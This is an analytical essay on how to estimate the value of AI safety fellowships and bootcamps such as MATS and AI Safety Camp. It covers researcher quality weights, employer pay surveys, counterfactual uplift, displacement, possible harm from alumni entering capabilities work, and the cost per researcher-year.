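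The rate also depends on who else is in the field. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (MATS, 2024) distinguishes iterators, who run experiments on established ideas, from connectors, who create new research agendas, and amplifiers, who manage and support other people's research. One of its contributors argued in the comments that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector achieve more together than 30 iterators. If that is right and each iterator counts as 1, the amplifier and connector together count for more than 25. But seven connectors would clearly not make the best team, so weights are reliable only for small changes to the field as it currently is. They can also go out of date. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work.

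### Job titles, ratings and citations

The easiest way to weight researchers is by job title, as the Center for AI Safety did when it counted a professor as ten scientists. But titles hardly distinguish members of the same fellowship cohort, most of whom go into similar junior posts.

Expert ratings can distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones, but an evaluator still has to convert the ratings into weights. MATS mentors score their fellows out of 10, and the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts, according to an analysis of the fellowship's selection process (MATS, 2026). If an evaluator used these scores directly as weights, a fellow with a perfect 10 would count for less than 1.4 times as much as the average fellow. If each extra point instead doubled the value of a fellow's research, a fellow with a 10 would count for eight times as much as one with a 7. An evaluator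 can't tell from the scores alone which conversion is better.

Mentors' scores for the four qualities MATS asks about also contain less information than four separate measures would, because a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them. Employers told MATS Research that they would like every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence, but they may learn less from it than they hope if mentors mostly record one general impression. Employers also said that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

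Citations avoid the conversion problem, since 300 citations are ten times as many as 30. But they take years to accumulate, and they may miss forum posts, the most common kind of publication among MATS alumni in the 2024 survey.

### What employers say they would pay

Evaluators can also ask employers to put a price on their staff. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for three years. It repeated the question with slightly different wording for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Nine of the 27 people who answered for a senior hire wanted at least $10 million.

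Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* put three different questions to 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders. The table gives medians for the first two surveys and means for 2024.

| Year and question | Junior hire | Senior hire | Senior ÷ junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: losing a recent hire for three years | $250,000 | $1.0 million | 4.0 |
| 2018: losing a recent hire for three years | $450,000 | $3.0 million | 6.7 |
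| 2024: hiring the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 | 5.1 |
| 2024: leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million | 5.3 |
| 2024: one more such person in the movement, for life | $2.04 million | $7.31 million | 3.6 |

The price of a junior hire varies 23-fold across the three 2024 questions, but the ratio of senior to junior prices stays between 3.6 and 6.7 in all five rows. An evaluator who needs a relative weight should therefore use the ratio rather than the dollar amounts.

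The dollar amounts have drawn most of the criticism. After the 2018 survey, readers asked why organisations that valued their staff so highly were not hiring faster. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* (2018) that the question concerned people whom employers had already found, trained and come to trust. An employer hiring someone new has to do all of that again, with a fair chance that the person won't work out. The person who wrote the question conceded that this framing was "probably a mistake".

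In 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* added more reasons for doubt. Most respondents seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. They may have forgotten the management time they would save by losing someone, and they had an interest in making their staff look valuable. Organisations that can easily raise money also have little use for more, so they would want a great deal of it in exchange for an employee. (This should roughly cancel out in the ratio, since it raises both prices.) Respondents may also have erred in the other direction, for example by overlooking that a junior hire may grow into a manager. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the precise figures.

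The ratio can also overstate differences in output, because employers subtract costs before they name a price. In an example from 80,000 Hours, one candidate produces $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. The first produces only 36% more but adds five times as much after costs ($50,000 against $10,000). An evaluator who uses the price ratio as a quality weight and then subtracts supervision costs elsewhere will count those costs twice.

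The jobs are also a poor match for research fellows. Typical junior hires in 2018 included events organisers and web developers as well as research assistants, and senior hires included chief executives. The 2024 survey's comparison of first and second choices is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it concerns two people competing for the same post. Based on the mean answers, the second choice was worth about two thirds as much as the first, for both junior and senior posts. But individual answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too difficult.

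### How unequal research output is

A weight of 20 is plausible only if researchers differ that much. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), reviewed evidence from many occupations and found that the top 1%'s share of total output ranges from about 4% to more than 80%. The highest figure is for companies funded by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, measured by market value. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations.

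Daniel and Todd also put the top 1%'s share of output in ordinary jobs such as cooking at 3.7%, which would make scientific productivity look hardly more unequal than cooking. That figure seems to be about twice the correct share, which is probably a little under 2%. By their own numbers, a cook better than 9,999 out of 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook, so the top 1% cannot produce 3.7% of the total.

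A scientist at the 99th percentile for career citations has 7.5 times as many as the median scientist. The most cited scientist in 1,000 has 14 times the median, and the most cited in 10,000 has 25 times. By this measure, fewer than one in 1,000 scientists would have a weight of 20 or more relative to the median.

There are reasons to expect more inequality among fellowship alumni. The citation data come from 2,887 physicists who published regularly for at least 20 years, so they leave out everyone who gave up, while a fellowship cohort includes people who will never publish again. Daniel and Todd noticed that inequality tends to be greater in more selective groups. Among scientists with above-average citations for papers in *Nature*, the top 1% receive 26% of the citations. Citations are also only a proxy for the usefulness of safety research, which could be more unequal than the attention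 it gets.

### How far anyone can predict it

A funder deciding on a grant can count only predictable differences between researchers, while an evaluator looking back at a cohort after 20 years can use what people actually achieved.

The citation data come from research by Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled the citations to each paper as the author's ability multiplied by luck:

citations to a paper = Q × p

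Q (ability) is fixed for each scientist, and p (luck) is drawn at random for each paper. Ability varies much less than luck. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many as the median paper. Over a long career, luck averages out and ability explains most of the difference between scientists. But many papers are needed for that, so for fellows with only one or two, comparing alumni by the citations to their first paper mostly measures luck.

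Forecasts based on a longer record still have large errors. When Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers, their forecast of a standard citation index was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40% of the most productive scientists. Earlier signs of talent have some predictive value. Each extra point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad (out of 42) is associated with 4.5% more citations later in a mathematical career, so a ten-point advantage is associated with about 55% more. Daniel and Todd still guessed that large, predictable differences are common in complex work, but they were a little less confident after the review.

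*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) provides some evidence from AI safety itself. It reports on an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

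The standard deviation of the changes is more informative than the average, which is near zero because the errors cancelled out. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8, so a typical change of 1.37 covers nearly half of that range. The record does not include the spread of the ratings themselves, which is needed to work out how well the first impressions predicted the later ones. The correlation between them would be only 0.06 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 at both times, and 0.58 if it was 1.5. The researcher also guessed the original ratings in retrospect, knowing how some of these people had turned out, which may have made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

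Fellowships have more information about applicants than a single meeting provides. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The analysis summarises this as at most about 25%, but two of the cohorts exceeded that, and the average was about 23%. An admitted applicant had a 70–78% chance of outscoring a rejected one on a coding test, but among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

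The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the result does not show that coding ability is irrelevant. Fellows with low test scores presumably got in because they were strong in other ways, which could hide a real benefit of coding ability among those admitted. The mentors' ratings are also a noisy target, since they correlated only weakly with separate reviews of fellows' research plans.

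When predictions are this uncertain, a funder should use less extreme weights in advance than an evaluator would use afterwards. Explaining a quarter of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If we assume that mentors' ratings track the logarithm of research value, and that these logarithms follow a bell curve, the right weight relative to the median is:

predicted weight = (weight at the same rank in actual outcomes)^correlation

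With a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted weight is the square root of the original. An applicant ranked at the 99th percentile would get a weight of 2.7 instead of 7.5, and a weight of 20 would shrink to 4.5. The rest of the inequality still exists, but nobody knows in advance whom it will favour.

### Three strong fellows and twelve others

Suppose a fellowship takes 15 people, of whom three have a weight of 20 and twelve have a weight of 1. The three account for 60 of the 72 units of total value, or 83%. Most of them would have entered the field anyway, so the uplift is 5 percentage points for them and 30 for the other twelve. The value the programme adds is:

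- from the three: 3 × 20 × 0.05 = 3.0
- from the twelve: 12 × 1 × 0.30 = 3.6

More than half of the added value comes from people who hold 17% of the total weight. An evaluator who multiplied the average weight of 4.8 by the average uplift of 25 percentage points for all 15 people would overstate the programme's effect, getting 15 × 4.8 × 0.25 = 18 instead of 6.6.

The balance depends on numbers that are very hard to measure. If the uplift for the three were 10 points instead of 5, they would contribute 6.0 and outweigh the rest. A study to tell those cases apart would have to distinguish, for example, a placement rate of 95% from one of 90%, which takes about 430 top participants in each group, or more than 140 cohorts of this size. The weight of 20 is also high compared with citation data, where the top fifth of career scientists receive 51% of the total. The three would need a weight of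 about 4.2 each to hold 51% here, and would then contribute only 0.6, against 3.6 from the rest.

The assessor who said that ML4Good runs its bootcamps mainly for the best three participants could reply that uplift is the wrong measure. If each of the three had a 90% chance of entering the field anyway, and the programme brings them in six months sooner, then at a quality weight of 20 each the speed-up is worth 3 × 0.9 × 20 × 0.5 = 27 quality-weighted years. The uplift for all 15 participants is worth about 24, at 3.6 discounted years per added researcher. Better training could also add value, which the general formula leaves out. Making the same people 10% more productive would add 5.4 quality-weighted years for each year the improvement lasted.

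This is a good argument for programmes that speed up their best participants by six months. But those participants are the most likely to have other offers, so a programme may save them the least time. The MATS alumni survey suggested an average speed-up of about 1.4 months for publications. If the three researchers' careers sped up by the same amount, the benefit would fall from 27 quality-weighted years to about 6.

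The argument for the other twelve gets stronger when we account for selectors' mistakes. If one of the twelve has a weight of 20 but nobody has noticed, other programmes will probably reject them too, so their uplift may well be 30 points. That person alone would add 20 × 0.30 = 6.0, nearly as much as the whole cohort in the original example.

Such people do seem to exist. Beth Barnes, who was running an AI evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center in 2023, told LawrenceC that she had probably missed the usual admission threshold for MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp. Attending made her much more confident in her coding. She had already worked at an AI company, so her case is better evidence that the admission test was unreliable than that the bootcamp greatly improved her abilities. The ML4Good assessor, by contrast, remembered no low-scoring participant who had turned out so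 well. These anecdotes don't show how common overlooked talent is.

Funders deciding whether to pay for a sixteenth place need a separate weight for the person who would fill it. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* pointed out that the marginal MATS graduate is worse than the median one. The sixteenth fellow's weight should therefore be close to that of the weakest people admitted, plus something for the chance that the selectors have underrated them. Using the cohort's average of 4.8 would greatly overstate the value of expansion.

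### Why small cohorts and stacked weights mislead

When a few fellows account for most of the value, the average of a small cohort depends heavily on chance. Suppose every fellow has a one-in-five chance of having a weight of 20 and otherwise has a weight of 1. The long-run average is 4.8. Among cohorts of 15, about one in six will include at most one fellow with a weight of 20 and average 2.3 or less, and about one in six will include five or more and average at least 7.3. A funder comparing two such cohorts would think one programme was three times as good as the other, even though the programmes are identical. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average would take about 250 fellows, or 17 cohorts.

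The problem gets worse as exceptional people become rarer. If one fellow in 100 has a weight of 381 and the rest have a weight of 1, the long-run average is still 4.8. But 86% of cohorts will include nobody exceptional and average exactly 1. Most of the others will include one exceptional fellow and average about 26, so no cohort's average will be close to 4.8.

The employer surveys show how this happens. In 2017, the mean price of a senior hire was $7.6 million with all the answers and $3.6 million without one outlier. If 24 people answered, as the 2018 write-up indicates, the outlier must have been about $100 million, more than half of the combined total. In 2018, 18 respondents said what Open Philanthropy should pay to add different kinds of people to the community. The median was higher for someone able to do technical safety research at a leading organisation than for someone able to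 do AI strategy research ($2.5 million against $1.43 million), but the mean was lower ($3.29 million against $3.95 million). Publishing the mean, the median and the result without the best participant would at least show readers when one person is responsible for the result.

Multiplying several weights together compounds their errors. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* multiplies weights for role, ability, topic and productivity. If each of the four weights is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. If the same person chose all four and set each one three times too high, the errors would not partly cancel, and the product would be 81 times too high. When programmes are compared this way, the one that ranks first is also more likely than the others to have benefited from errors.

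The weights can also overlap. The Center for AI Safety defined its role weight as a comparison between people whose work is otherwise similar, so it should not include ability. But one argument for the gap between scientists and PhD students was that scientists have many more citations, which partly reflects ability. If an evaluator gives professors a weight of 10 because they tend to be more able, then multiplies by another 10 for ability, the total is 100 and ability has been counted twice. The evaluator could avoid both the double counting and the multiplication by asking an expert how many hours of one person's work they would trade for an hour of another's. The answer would still be a guess, though, and readers could no longer see which part of it they disagreed with.

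## What researcher-years leave out

The general formula gives every added researcher-year the same value, however many people already work in the field. Holton and Yagudin had a reason for counting heads in their assessment of AI Safety Camp, which they took from models of economic growth:

field output = researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort includes hours worked, and productivity is the quality of what a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation, usually a number from 0 to 1, measures how well the field matches people to projects. Holton and Yagudin argued that only the number of researchers can grow without limit, since effort is limited to 24 hours a day, productivity has a maximum and allocation stops at 1. They also doubted that a short camp could change effort, productivity or allocation for long.

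The economist Chad Jones, whom they quote, was explaining what can sustain growth indefinitely, whereas a funder is choosing a grant this year. If allocation is 0.5, raising it to 1 doubles the field's output, just as doubling the number of researchers would. Productivity may also be far below its limit now that one person can direct many AI agents.

### Why twice the researchers may not mean twice the progress

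In this identity, output is proportional to headcount. Growth economists often allow for diminishing returns by raising the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1. An added researcher then contributes λ times the field's average. If λ is 0.5, doubling the field raises output by 41%. An evaluator who credits each added researcher with average output would then overstate their contribution by a factor of two. There seems to be no published estimate of λ for AI safety.

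*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* (2026), an essay from Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation, argues that returns from additional researchers are already falling, especially for those outside the top 10%. It argues that good technical and policy ideas now outnumber the people who can get governments and companies to implement them. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, based on the organisations' own experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

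Returns to adding researchers could fall because newcomers choose the same topics and repeat each other's work. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to stay in research. Ten people spread across ten neglected questions will probably learn more than ten on one crowded topic, even though the headcount is the same.

Growing quickly also has drawbacks. MATS said in 2023 that it was trying to pursue as many lines of research at once as was prudent. It thought more careful, sequential work would be wiser if powerful AI were further away.

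Experienced supervisors are scarce, so each newcomer leaves less supervision for the others and may lower their productivity. This means the four factors are not independent. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd argued that it should have credited programmes for producing research leads, who plan and supervise projects. He cited Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, who says that mentoring at MATS helped him become a research lead.

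Linda Linsefors, who helps run the camp, replied that it accepts much less experienced research leads than MATS does. Some are learning the job as they go, which can cause problems, but accepting them lets the camp run many more projects. Holton agreed that mentor training should have its own model. The assessment had treated effects as negligible if it could not measure them.

### How much a topic is worth

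In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the Center for AI Safety ran a simple test of how much its results depend on research topics. It assumed that every participant starts on a topic weighted 0 and that the programme gives each of them some chance of moving to one weighted 100. The expected gain is the probability multiplied by the weight, so a 10% chance of moving to a topic weighted 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving to one weighted 1,000.

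This is why the modellers found that plausible views about research topics could change a result by a factor of a thousand. The best of their four student programmes scored only about 72 times as high per dollar as the worst.

A careful survey could establish the probability by recording what people work on before and after a programme, but the weight given to a research topic depends on how advanced AI systems will go wrong and whether research on that topic would have helped. Someone who expects models to deceive their developers may value interpretability highly, while someone who mainly worries about criminals using an obedient model may give it almost no weight.

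Surveying experts would only collect these opinions. A larger sample would measure the average opinion more precisely, but wouldn't make it more likely to be right. The choice of average also matters a great deal. If nine experts give a topic a weight of 1 and a tenth gives it 1,000, the mean is about 101, the geometric mean is about 2 and the median is 1.

The problem is smaller when two programmes move people from the same topic into the same new one, because the disputed weight multiplies both results and cancels out of the comparison. Evaluators could therefore report added researcher-years separately for each topic and let funders apply their own weights. Separate figures don't help a funder choose between an interpretability camp and an AI governance camp.

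### Work that counts for nothing

The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that its unit, the QARY, gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. It also gives no value to the work of operations managers, grantmakers and anyone else who doesn't do technical research. In 2025, 74 people took part in the three-month fellowship at GovAI, which works on AI governance. That year, alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Senate. A fellow who gave up technical research to advise a senator would count as a loss in QARYs.

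Clay argued in 2025 that the whole pipeline has this bias. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for non-researchers, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He reasoned that a research fellowship will reject someone at the 94th percentile for research, even if that person would be at the 99th percentile in government or advocacy. The people it accepts gain contacts and evidence of commitment, which later help them get management and policy jobs, so the field fills those jobs with people whose best skills are in research. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the subject and was only moderately confident.

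One experienced hiring manager disagreed about managers, and would choose a former researcher over a career manager with an MBA. The researcher could learn to manage people, but the career manager would be unlikely to learn enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described once trying to teach technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. Both replies are about people who lead technical work, so they are much weaker objections for jobs in communications or finance.

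Another reader suggested that employers train so few beginners in operations because bad operations work can damage the whole organisation, while a weak junior researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time.

More recent numbers are less lopsided than Clay's. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* counts about seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 fellows in 2026, against 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. Non-researchers are therefore 11–13% of all fellows. By the same essay's estimate, a few hundred people do non-research work today, compared with a few thousand researchers. That proportion is similar, so the training figures alone don't prove an imbalance.

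But the 300 cover very different careers, including journalism, European policy and founding companies. The essay estimates that existing programmes lead to only five to ten hires a year of people who build the field itself, such as those who run fellowships. It announced a new programme, the Generator Residency, to produce more. The first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026). Their projects included workshops for mid-career professionals, a shared directory of talent and work as chiefs of staff. Such jobs would add no researcher-years directly, even if all 27 residents stayed in them for a decade.

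These jobs may be worth far more than zero, as grantmaking shows. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the 11 members of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million each. If one more grantmaker could make $14 million do 10% more good, the improvement would be worth $1.4 million, enough to fund a researcher at $80,000 a year for about 17 years.

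The 10% improvement is an invented figure, and the next grantmaker will probably add less than the average one. But a year of grantmaking would be worth less than a year of research only if the improvement were below about 0.6%.

Operations staff have no such budget to divide. The Center for AI Safety suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, so that a funder at least treats every programme the same way. Evaluators could ask the head of a research organisation how many researcher-years they would give up to keep a good head of operations. Żurek thinks such a hire might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. The answers would be rough, but probably better than counting operations staff as worth zero researcher-years.

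The formula also leaves out the value of the work participants give up. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such a move can succeed, but an evaluator would still need to subtract the value of the work the doctors left.

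### Alumni who start organisations

When MATS asked alumni in 2024 about other results of the programme, several named new organisations: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. Apollo Research owed its existence to MATS, while MATS had probably only brought Timaeus's agenda forward. Alumni said that without MATS, Cadenza Labs probably wouldn't have existed in any form, and PRISM Eval possibly wouldn't have either.

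These answers imply very different values. Suppose an organisation employs 20 researchers for five years. It accounts for up to 100 researcher-years if it would not have existed otherwise, but at most 20 if it would otherwise have started a year later.

Many of the new organisation's staff would have done research elsewhere. If that is true of 80 of its 100 researcher-years, the organisation adds 20, the same as the hypothetical fellowship, which added five researchers for four years each. A new organisation can also change what the field works on. If its agenda makes the other 80 years 25% more useful, that is worth another 20 researcher-years, and the organisation contributes twice as much as the fellowship.

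Even a small chance of such a result can be worth more than a programme's uplift. If each of 120 fellows has a 1% chance of starting an organisation worth 40 researcher-years, the expected value is 48 researcher-years. An uplift of 5 percentage points, at four years per additional researcher, is worth 24. As with exceptional researchers, one cohort is a poor guide to the programme's value, because about 30% of cohorts would produce no such organisation.

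Counting founders can also mislead. The 10% of MATS alumni who have co-founded start-ups would be about 45 of its 446 fellows, but they would account for fewer organisations if some founded one together. Apollo and Leap Labs are on MATS's list, and AI Safety Camp's organisers also list founders of both among its alumni. Żurek guessed that a few dozen organisations start up in the field each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She found no solid evidence on whether the field has too few founders.

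### How a programme could do harm

Holton and Yagudin assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp harmed neither its participants nor the field. Critics have questioned both assumptions. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) listed their concerns that rapid recruitment trains people who end up advancing AI capabilities and fills the field with naive newcomers who defer too readily to others. He called these concerns real and important.

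More recent figures suggest that a minority of alumni do work on capabilities, though it is unclear how large a minority.

| Data | In AI safety | In capabilities or similar roles | Second group per 100 in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey of MATS alumni | 78% | 1.4% | about 2 |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, nine fellowships | about 80% | 4.5% | about 6 |
| MATS career data, reported in 2026 | 8 for every 1 | 1 for every 8 | about 13 |

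The rows are not strictly comparable because the 4.5% covers everyone at a leading AI company outside its safety teams. People also disagree about what counts as capabilities work. One of the MATS alumni who classified their work as capabilities was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety.

A model can include harm by giving capabilities work a negative weight. To think about the size of that weight, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

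This ratio is the right measure if what matters is how much safety research people finish before AI reaches a dangerous level, and if everyone in each group is equally productive. Each new capabilities researcher then cancels out a tenth of a safety researcher, a weight of −0.1. Someone from MATS put the break-even point at about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, a weight of −0.01, but did not think 10 was unreasonable.

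The weight should apply only to people whose careers the programme changed. The invented fellowship had 70 alumni in AI safety, five of whom it had added. At a placement ratio of 8:1, it would have about nine alumni in capabilities. If three of those nine would otherwise have done something unrelated to AI, and each counts as −0.1, the net gain is 5 − 0.3 = 4.7 safety researchers. The programme would do net harm only if each capabilities researcher cancelled out more than about 1.7 safety researchers. An evaluator who used the placement ratio instead would put that threshold at eight, which would make the programme look far safer than it is.

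A fellowship could also keep people out of capabilities work. Kidd has said that many MATS fellows gave up highly paid industry jobs or could easily have got them. If the fellowship kept three people out, the same calculation gives 5.3 researchers instead of 4.7.

The assumption of equal productivity is doubtful because fellowship alumni hired by the best AI companies may be much more productive than the average capabilities researcher. Safety research can also speed up AI development. Another commenter worried about methods that make today's models reliable enough to deploy but will not work on much more capable ones. A model that sorts people by job title would count the work of those who invent such methods as purely beneficial.

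A third commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about existential risk. If so, those efforts have probably done great harm. Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay, replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She thinks that without that movement, the world would have gained little time and would understand the danger less. She expects today's programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones did, because the industry now attracts so many people and so much money without them. Her argument is stronger for new programmes than for past ones, because nobody can say how much later the companies would have started without the earlier efforts.

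Evaluators also disagree about safety jobs at AI companies. MATS Research reports in their favour that people can study some of this work only at those companies. A change that reduces a model's harmful outputs must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and only the companies' own engineers can test that in their production systems.

*Don't just aim for frontier labs* (2026) argues that safety depends on how and where people use a system, so expertise is also needed far from its developer. This supports placing people more widely, but doesn't imply that jobs at frontier labs do harm. A commenter on the capacity-building essay was more hostile to those jobs and hoped that few recent recruits would end up in them. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Kidd discussed how blurred the line between safety and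 capabilities work has become.

Placement data can't settle how much weight to give safety work at companies, so evaluators should show how the total changes with that weight. If two of the fellowship's five added researchers join company safety teams, the total is five with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 0, and two with a weight of −0.5.

### Counting papers, citations or adopted methods

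An evaluator could instead measure what the alumni produce. MATS reports that by early 2026 its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or about one paper for every three fellows and 49 citations per paper. The papers' h-index was 37, meaning 37 of them had at least 37 citations each.

Counting papers favours people who split one result into several publications, and it misses most policy work, such as a memo to a minister. Holton and Yagudin used publications mainly because they found the research too hard to judge. They noted that it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety and how much it helps capabilities. The camp's organisers could also point to about $600,000 in outside grants for follow-on projects. Such grants show that outside funders found the projects promising, but the money is a cost of the research and shouldn't count as a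 benefit.

Citations at least distinguish a paper that others use from one that nobody reads, but they are hard to attribute to a programme. MATS lists a paper with 113 citations on how training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, and names one of its eight authors as the fellow. Splitting the citations equally would give the fellow about 14. If the other seven would have published much the same paper without the fellow, the programme contributed even less.

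Citations also favour crowded topics, where there are more people to cite each paper. A programme seeking a high score would send its fellows into the largest subfields, even if they would be more useful elsewhere. And a citation counts the same whether the person citing the paper wants to make models safer or more powerful.

Counting the methods that AI companies, regulators or other researchers adopt would come closer to the purpose of the work. The count could also include policy, such as a testing requirement that a government puts into law. But companies are most likely to adopt methods that improve their products, and they might have developed those anyway. The count would also miss negative results that save other researchers time, and methods meant for AI systems that don't exist yet. Adoption is also rare. If one cohort in five produced an adopted method, an evaluator who studied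 five cohorts would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

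## A complete estimate and how funders use it

Suppose a funder is considering a $4 million grant for a fellowship with 100 places. Seventy of the fellows will later work in AI safety, each added researcher contributes 3.6 discounted years, and everyone has a quality weight of 1. The funder still has to guess how many of the 70 would have entered the field anyway, how much sooner the fellowship gets those people started, and what share of the posts would otherwise have stayed empty.

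In the central case, 50 of the 70 would have entered anyway. The other 20 enter because of the fellowship and contribute 20 × 3.6 = 72 years. The first 50 each start six months sooner, which adds 25 years and brings the total to 97. If 60% of the posts would otherwise have stayed empty, 58 researcher-years remain, at about $69,000 each.

| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who would have entered anyway | 65 | 50 | 30 |
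| Speed-up, in years | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of posts not otherwise filled | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Years from added researchers | 18 | 72 | 144 |
| Years from speed-up | 16 | 25 | 30 |
| Researcher-years after displacement | 10 | 58 | 157 |
| Cost per researcher-year | $389,000 | $69,000 | $26,000 |

Speed-up supplies nearly half the value in the pessimistic case but only about a sixth in the optimistic one.

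### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, gives these results:

| Input | At its pessimistic value | At its optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who would have entered anyway | 30 years, $132,000 each | 95 years, $42,000 each |
| Share of posts not otherwise filled | 29 years, $137,000 each | 87 years, $46,000 each |
| Speed-up | 51 years, $79,000 each | 73 years, $55,000 each |

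In this example, speed-up matters least. An error of five people in the number who would have entered anyway changes the total by about nine years, roughly as much as an error of 10 percentage points in the share of unfilled posts. Evaluators have paid far more attention to what alumni would have done otherwise than to who else would have got their jobs, although the two questions matter about equally here.

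The inputs held fixed are uncertain too. With a 30% discount rate instead of 20%, an added researcher contributes 2.7 years and the cost rises to $84,000 per researcher-year. With no discount, the cost falls to $30,000. Halving the quality weight doubles the cost.

The budget may also be too low. At $40,000 per fellow, it wouldn't even cover the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers for summer 2027. If the full cost were $60,000 per fellow, each researcher-year would cost $103,000. But the estimate leaves out research done during the fellowship. One hundred people working for 10 to 12 weeks do about 20 researcher-years, and if half of that is additional, the central total rises from 58 to nearly 70.

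### Why the extreme cases exaggerate the range

The optimistic total is 15 times the pessimistic one, but each requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the evaluator assigns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to each input's pessimistic, central and optimistic values. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are pessimistic is 0.25³, or 1.6%.

Random sampling takes this into account. A computer picks a value for each input according to its probability, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Evaluators usually draw from a continuous range, but three possible values per input give only 27 combinations, so we can calculate the answer exactly. About 80% of draws fall between 25 and 104 researcher-years, a fourfold range instead of a fifteenfold one. The corresponding cost is $38,000 to $158,000 per researcher-year.

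The average is 62 researcher-years, so the expected cost is $64,000 per researcher-year. Averaging the cost per researcher-year across all draws would instead give $91,000, because a few draws have very high costs. A funder who makes many such grants should use the $64,000 figure, since their total spending divided by total researcher-years will be close to it.

The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. If one enthusiastic person chose all three inputs, their errors probably go together and the true range is wider. But a crowded job market could make the errors cancel. Few fellows would have entered the field on their own, which raises the estimate, but other candidates would have filled most of the posts, which lowers it. If 30 fellows would have entered anyway and 30% of posts would otherwise have been empty, the total is 48 researcher-years. If those figures are 65 and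 90%, it is 45. Both totals are close to the central estimate of 58.

Sampling also can't correct a range that excludes the true value. If only 10% of the posts would have stayed empty, every draw from a range of 30% to 90% will be too high.

### Paying an existing researcher instead

Funders could instead spend the $4 million on existing researchers. In their 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin put the cost of funding an existing researcher at about $80,000 a year, based on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and the cost of creating a new one through the camp at about $40,000. The $40,000 covers the new researcher's whole career, so at 3.6 discounted years per researcher, the camp costs about $11,000 per year of research, compared with $80,000 for an existing researcher.

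The invented fellowship's cost per researcher-year is much closer to the $80,000 needed to pay an existing researcher for a year. Its budget could fund 50 researcher-years of work by existing researchers, and in the central case the fellowship produces 58. In the simulation, it costs less than $80,000 per researcher-year in 59% of draws.

80,000 Hours made a similar comparison in *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014). It estimated that its advice would redirect at least 85 years of people's labour over the next four years. It had used 13 years of labour and enough money to pay for about five more. To justify those 18 years, the advice had to make the redirected labour about 20% more valuable.

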